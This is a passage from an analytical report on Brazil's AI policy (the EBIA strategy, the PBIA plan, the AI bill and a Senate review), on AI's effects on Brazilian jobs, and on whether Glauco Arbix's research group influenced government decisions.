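Low wages also make replacement less profitable. Suppose the clerk in the table costs a Brazilian employer R$3,000 a month, and an AI system able to do the exposed tasks costs R$2,500 a month to install and run. The system would save at most about R$1,785 of the clerk's time each month, so the employer would lose money by buying it. If a German clerk with the same exposure costs the equivalent of R$20,000 a month, the same system would save about R$11,900, and the employer would gain by buying it.

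Comin and Meireles both rely on this argument, which is a good one but depends on the price of AI. If the system's cost fell to R$1,000, the Brazilian employer would gain too. Arbix himself claims that AI drastically cuts the cost of cognition, which is a reason to doubt that low wages will protect Brazilian office workers for long.

Adoption also takes time. Comin said in 2023 that small and medium-sized Brazilian companies used the new technologies very little, and that even cloud computing was rare outside large firms. Kaufman said that much of the market was still digitising basic processes. Adoption may have sped up in the three years since, because chatbots need much less preparation than the systems Comin and Kaufman were describing.

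Slow adoption limits the benefits of AI as well as the job losses. Gmyrek and his co-authors used household and labour surveys from 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries, and adjusted exposure to AI for whether people used computers at work. They estimated that generative AI could automate 2–5% of jobs and make another 8–12% more productive. They could not tell which of these effects would prevail in a further 14–21%. Poor access to digital technology held back nearly half of the jobs that stood to benefit. This finding strengthens Arbix's case for investment in infrastructure and skills, since without them Brazil could suffer some of the losses and miss many of the gains.

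### What has happened to jobs so far?

In *Evidências sobre políticas de mercado de trabalho e implicações para o Brasil*, a 2025 review by the research network J-PAL and the Inter-American Development Bank, Mancha, Cavalcanti and colleagues found that new technology had mixed effects on jobs, productivity and earnings. The review covers automation and digitalisation as well as AI, so it is a better guide to the effects of new technology in general than to those of the newest AI models.

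In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, Duque, who writes for the economics institute FGV IBRE, gives early evidence for Brazil from the period of generative AI. He distinguishes exposure to AI from its actual impact. He estimates that 30 million workers are affected and finds falls in employment and income concentrated among people aged 18 to 29, which he links to the replacement of tasks in entry-level jobs. Total employment could still grow, as Meireles projected, while young people find it harder to get a first job. The novices who gained most from AI in the customer support study were already employed.

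## How has the group judged and influenced Brazil's AI policy?

Since 2021 Brazil's federal government has issued a national AI strategy (EBIA) and a more detailed plan (PBIA), and Congress is considering a bill to regulate AI. Arbix has commented briefly on all three, and his group has taken part in studies, debates and partnerships on AI policy. It is hard to show that any of this changed what the government did.

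### From EBIA to PBIA

The science ministry issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) on April 6, 2021. It contains 73 actions in nine areas. Three areas apply across the whole policy: law and ethics, governance, and international relations. The other six are education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, industry, public services, and public safety.

The government later chose priorities among these actions, as Brandão (2024) explains in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence centers in Brazil*. Brandão was at C4AI in 2021 but wrote this article for Cetic.br. In governance, the government kept one of 15 actions as a priority, to create an AI observatory that could connect with observatories abroad. In research and entrepreneurship, it reorganised seven actions into three, which depended directly or indirectly on new AI research centres.

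An observatory is a sensible first step, because a government can hardly manage a technology without measuring its use. But collecting data doesn't determine which ministry is in charge or who must act when a public AI system fails.

The ministry began to revise EBIA in December 2023 and expected to finish by May 2024. In March 2024, at a meeting of the national science and technology council, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked for something more ambitious. The government launched the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) for 2024–2028 that July. This account comes from Penna's (2025) presentation to the Senate, *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial*. Penna is a director of CGEE, a policy research centre that helped to draft PBIA.

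PBIA has five areas: infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation, and regulation. Penna describes it as more focused than EBIA, although it has more actions, with 54 for the long term and 27 for the medium term. The main differences are that PBIA has a budget and lists specific things to build. The budget is R$23.03 billion up to 2028, counting loans and money from companies as well as government spending. The things to build include a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world, a cloud computing service under national control, and language models trained on Brazilian data.

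### Where PBIA stands in late 2026

On August 20, 2026, Lula announced an AI infrastructure package under PBIA. Executive Digest's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* (2026) put it at R$2.2 billion, while Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) put it at R$2.5 billion. Either figure is about a tenth of PBIA's budget.

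The supercomputer is the largest single item, and it is late. In *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, Queiroz (2026) reports that the foundation handling the R$959 million purchase suspended the tender on October 29, the second postponement in a month. Bidders will have 35 working days to respond once new specifications are published, so the foundation will probably choose a supplier in 2027. The supplier may take up to 520 days to deliver, which could push the machine's arrival to 2028 or 2029, when PBIA will be ending or over.

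The government has also slightly lowered its ambitions for the supercomputer. PBIA aimed for the world's top five, but InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026) reported in August that the machine would be in the top ten.

The tender documents justify the purchase partly as a way to depend less on foreign technology. To favour this aim, the organisers gave national production a weight of 20% in the scoring of bids and cut the weight of price from 30% to 10%. But a supplier can score well on national production by assembling the machine in Brazil, even if foreign companies design and control its main AI chips. The supplier must also offer some computing power before the machine is installed, and Queiroz found no clear requirement that this temporary capacity be in Brazil.

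EBIA's status is less clear. A Senate report from December 2025 treated it as still in force, with EBIA as the overall strategy and PBIA as the plan for implementing it. It is unclear whether the ministry finished revising EBIA.

### A study for the British Embassy

Arbix's group surveyed Brazil's AI institutions at about the time EBIA came out. The British Embassy in Brazil sponsored the study in partnership with Brazil's foreign ministry. Arbix coordinated the team of researchers from C4AI and Cebrap, which included Brandão and Fabio Cozman, C4AI's director. The embassy's report, *A inteligência artificial no Brasil e no Reino Unido*, is undated, but its latest sources date from about April 2021. It describes the national strategy as still in preparation, so it does not assess EBIA.

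The researchers compiled published statistics and interviewed officials, business people and academics. They thank 17 people by name, including Carlos Américo Pacheco, then the head of FAPESP. Most are from public agencies, companies and industry federations, and none represents a trade union or a consumer group. The researchers do not explain how they chose these people or what they asked them.

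| Measure in the study | Brazil | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI publications, 2016–2020 | 2,683 | 8,954 |
| Articles on AI in health, 2020 | 164 | 678 |
| Articles on AI in agriculture, 2020 | 750 | 515 |
| Government readiness for AI, world rank | 40th | 2nd |
| Global Innovation Index, world rank | 62nd | 4th |

Brazil's lead in agriculture is the study's most striking result, but the agriculture count is inconsistent with the total for all AI research. The study also reports 600 Brazilian articles on AI in agriculture for 2016. If the years between were similar, agriculture alone would account for more than 3,000 articles over the five years, which exceeds the reported total of 2,683. The two counts come from different databases, which probably define AI research differently. The figures may be useful for comparing the two countries on one measure, but adding or subtracting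 them would be misleading.

The study also counted 702 Brazilian AI start-ups, just over half of them in the state of São Paulo. It repeated an estimate by Accenture and Frontier Economics that AI could add more than US$400 billion to Brazil's economy in 15 years, but did not examine the estimate's assumptions.

In it, Arbix and his co-authors expected Brazil to advance quickly and become a world reference in AI within a few years. Brandão later found that Brazil fell from 13th to 17th place in the number of academic papers on AI between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023. Its output rose by about half, but other countries' output grew faster.

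Arbix was also less critical of Brazilian institutions in the study than elsewhere. He and his co-authors wrote that Brazil's innovation laws were as good as those of the leading scientific countries, though they conceded that some uncertainties remained. In his 2021 chapter on innovation, by contrast, he gave legal uncertainty as one reason Brazilian firms abandon ambitious projects. The difference may come from the study's purpose, since the embassy wanted to encourage cooperation and investment.

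The study recommended closer cooperation in three broad fields:

- The two governments could work together on rules for AI, partly through the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that Brazil had joined in December 2020.
- Universities could exchange more students and researchers, and sign more agreements with each other.
- Technology companies could invest in each other's markets, with Brazil as the way into the rest of Latin America.

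It listed health, the environment, sustainable growth, finance and education as shared priorities. The proposals don't give costs or deadlines or name the institutions responsible, so it is hard to check whether anyone carried them out.

### Two articles in *Valor Econômico*

It is unclear what Arbix's group thought of EBIA when it was new, because no direct assessment by the group's members from 2021 to 2023 has been found.

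Arbix's first clear criticism of the government's AI policy came in early March 2024, in a newspaper article about the government's new guidelines for industry, *A economia do futuro precisa de foco e metas claras* ("The economy of the future needs focus and clear goals"). He and his four co-authors wrote that the government's current plans had an "enormous gap" on AI, and that Brazilian research institutions and companies did not even have computers that could run the large generative models of the day efficiently. The co-authors were Fernanda De Negri, a director of Ipea; Helena Nader, president of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences; and the businessmen Laércio Cosentino and Pedro Wongtschowski.

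The article supported a proposal from the Conselhão, a council that advises the president on economic and social development. One of the council's working groups had suggested a programme of federally supported technology hubs for clean fuels, biotechnology, the Amazon and AI. The AI hub would be a national network of research groups working with public data, much like the national ecosystem that Arbix advocated later that year. The article discussed hydrogen and ethanol in more detail than AI, and gave a target price for hydrogen but no comparable target for AI.

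More broadly, they complained that the government's industrial "missions" were too vague. In their view, a good mission has goals and clear indicators of success or failure.

By December 2, 2025, Arbix was more positive. In the article that launched the university's chair with Google, Pacheco and colleagues wrote that Brazil had taken positive steps with EBIA and PBIA, but they called a leap in digital infrastructure and professional training "more than urgent". They also asked for regulatory sandboxes. They suggested simple applications from other developing countries as models for Brazil, such as a system for detecting fake medicines in Nigeria.

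The simplest explanation for the change is that the government launched PBIA between the two articles. Arbix had complained that the government's plans included little for AI, and it then announced R$23 billion. He may not have changed his mind, because he was judging different things in the two articles. The first is mainly about industrial policy and never mentions EBIA by name, although EBIA was then nearly three years old.

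The occasion may also have mattered. In 2024 the authors were arguing for a proposal they wanted the government to adopt. In 2025 Arbix was writing with a Google director to launch a partnership, and people seldom use a launch to criticise a government whose cooperation they will need.

His main request in both articles was for more computing power, and this complaint is still valid because the supercomputer has been delayed. In 2024, he and his colleagues also judged policies by whether they had clear indicators of success or failure. But in the 2025 article, Pacheco and colleagues praised PBIA without asking whether it has such indicators.

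### The Senate's review

In a review from the same month, the Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), Senator Marcos Pontes assessed EBIA and PBIA as a single national policy, using official documents and public hearings held in 2025. He judged it on nine criteria, including planning, participation, budgeting and accountability. He found that the policy partly met eight and was insufficient on the ninth, risk management.

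Pontes credited PBIA with describing Brazil's problems more practically than EBIA had, including its shortages of computing power and skilled people. But he found no quantified targets with dates, no baseline for measuring progress, and no formal division of responsibilities between the bodies involved. He also found no public account of what the money spent from PBIA's R$23 billion had achieved.

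This assessment is more demanding than Arbix's, and more useful because it gives reasons for each criterion. However, it relies on documents and testimony and does not measure what the programmes achieved. Pontes was also partly judging his own work, since he was science minister when the ministry issued EBIA. His criticisms of EBIA are more credible because he had little to gain from them, but his role could have made him more generous about its goals.

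He made six recommendations to the president, who is free to ignore them:

1. Create a public panel of AI indicators, broken down by region, subject and population group.
2. Fund AI research centres over several years, with targets for their impact.
3. Train more people at federal institutes and state universities, especially in the north, northeast and centre-west.
4. Set up a permanent body to coordinate the ministries.
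5. Write rules on auditing algorithms and assessing their impact.
6. Connect AI policy to industrial policy, with incentives for companies that meet ethical and technical standards.

Arbix would probably agree with most of these. The sixth addresses the gap he had complained about in 2024, and Pontes, like Arbix, regards the health service's data as one of Brazil's main advantages. The biggest difference from the 2025 article is in oversight. Pontes supports sandboxes, as Pacheco and colleagues do, but he also wants independent audits of the algorithms the state uses. Their article does not mention audits, although Arbix had made auditability one of his main demands in 2020. Audits can find problems that appear after a system has been tested in a sandbox and put into wide use, for example when a hospital's patients change and a diagnostic tool becomes less accurate.

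### The AI bill

Bill 2338/2023 would give Brazil its first general law on AI. Like the European Union's AI Act, it sets stricter duties for systems that pose greater risks. Developers and users of high-risk systems would have to document how the systems work, record failures, and let people intervene, including by immediately suspending a system that causes serious harm. The bill also includes principles of non-discrimination, transparency and explainability. In 2020, Arbix called for systems that people can understand and check. The bill comes closer to meeting that demand than the voluntary steps he drew from the Toronto Declaration do.

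His published comment on the bill is much weaker than this might suggest. Pacheco and colleagues say that the bill seeks to regulate AI by governing risks and that debate is well under way, but they do not say whether Congress should pass it.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has held it since. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. If deputies amend the bill, it must return to the Senate, so an agreement in advance could save time. In July, Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo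 do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still in charge of the text in late August. No vote appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

The delay also matters for EBIA and PBIA. Both rest on executive decisions, which a later government can change without a vote in Congress, so they are easier to undo than a law would be.

### Has the group influenced policy?

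C4AI held a public discussion of AI regulation with a congressman in 2021, the foreign ministry supported the group's study with the British Embassy, and Arbix publicly backed a proposal that had reached the president. These activities document the group's participation in policy, but they don't show that the government acted differently as a result.

The best evidence that the group influenced policy is the timing of PBIA. Arbix and his colleagues complained about the gap on AI in an article in early March 2024, Lula asked for an AI plan that month, and PBIA promised computing power and support for research centres, both of which they had wanted. But the ministry was already revising EBIA, and the Brazilian Academy of Sciences had published recommendations on AI in 2023. Penna describes the roles of the science council, the ministry and CGEE in preparing PBIA, and does not mention the Conselhão.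 The article may have added to the pressure, but the government had other reasons to act.

C4AI might also have influenced policy by example. In the British Embassy study, C4AI's own researchers call it a pioneering initiative and a national reference for building other AI centres. FAPESP and the federal government have since chosen ten more centres. They opened the competition for the first six in 2019, the same year as the competition that created C4AI, so C4AI cannot have inspired it. C4AI could have influenced the second competition, in 2021, which led to the other four. C4AI also predates EBIA, so EBIA did not create it, although Penna lists it among the 11 centres that EBIA established.

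The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA) offers the group a more direct route to influence. It grew out of the one governance action that EBIA kept as a priority, and PBIA includes it too. OBIA lists C4AI as a partner, but it is unclear whether the centre supplies data, staff, advice or only its name. There is no public evidence that C4AI has helped to choose OBIA's indicators. Doing so could give it real influence, because officials are more likely to deal with problems they can see in the data. The Senado Federal report doesn't mention OBIA, even though the report's first recommendation is a national panel of indicators.

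The same report cites none of the group's work. It mentions C4AI once, under the name "C4AI Saúde" ("C4AI Health"), as one of the ten centres that the science ministry created with FAPESP and Brazil's internet steering committee. C4AI is neither a health centre nor one of those ten.

The group may also have influenced policy without leaving a public record. Arbix and Pacheco have both held senior government posts, and officials may have asked them for advice in private. Minutes of meetings, drafts of PBIA or an official's own account could show whether they did.
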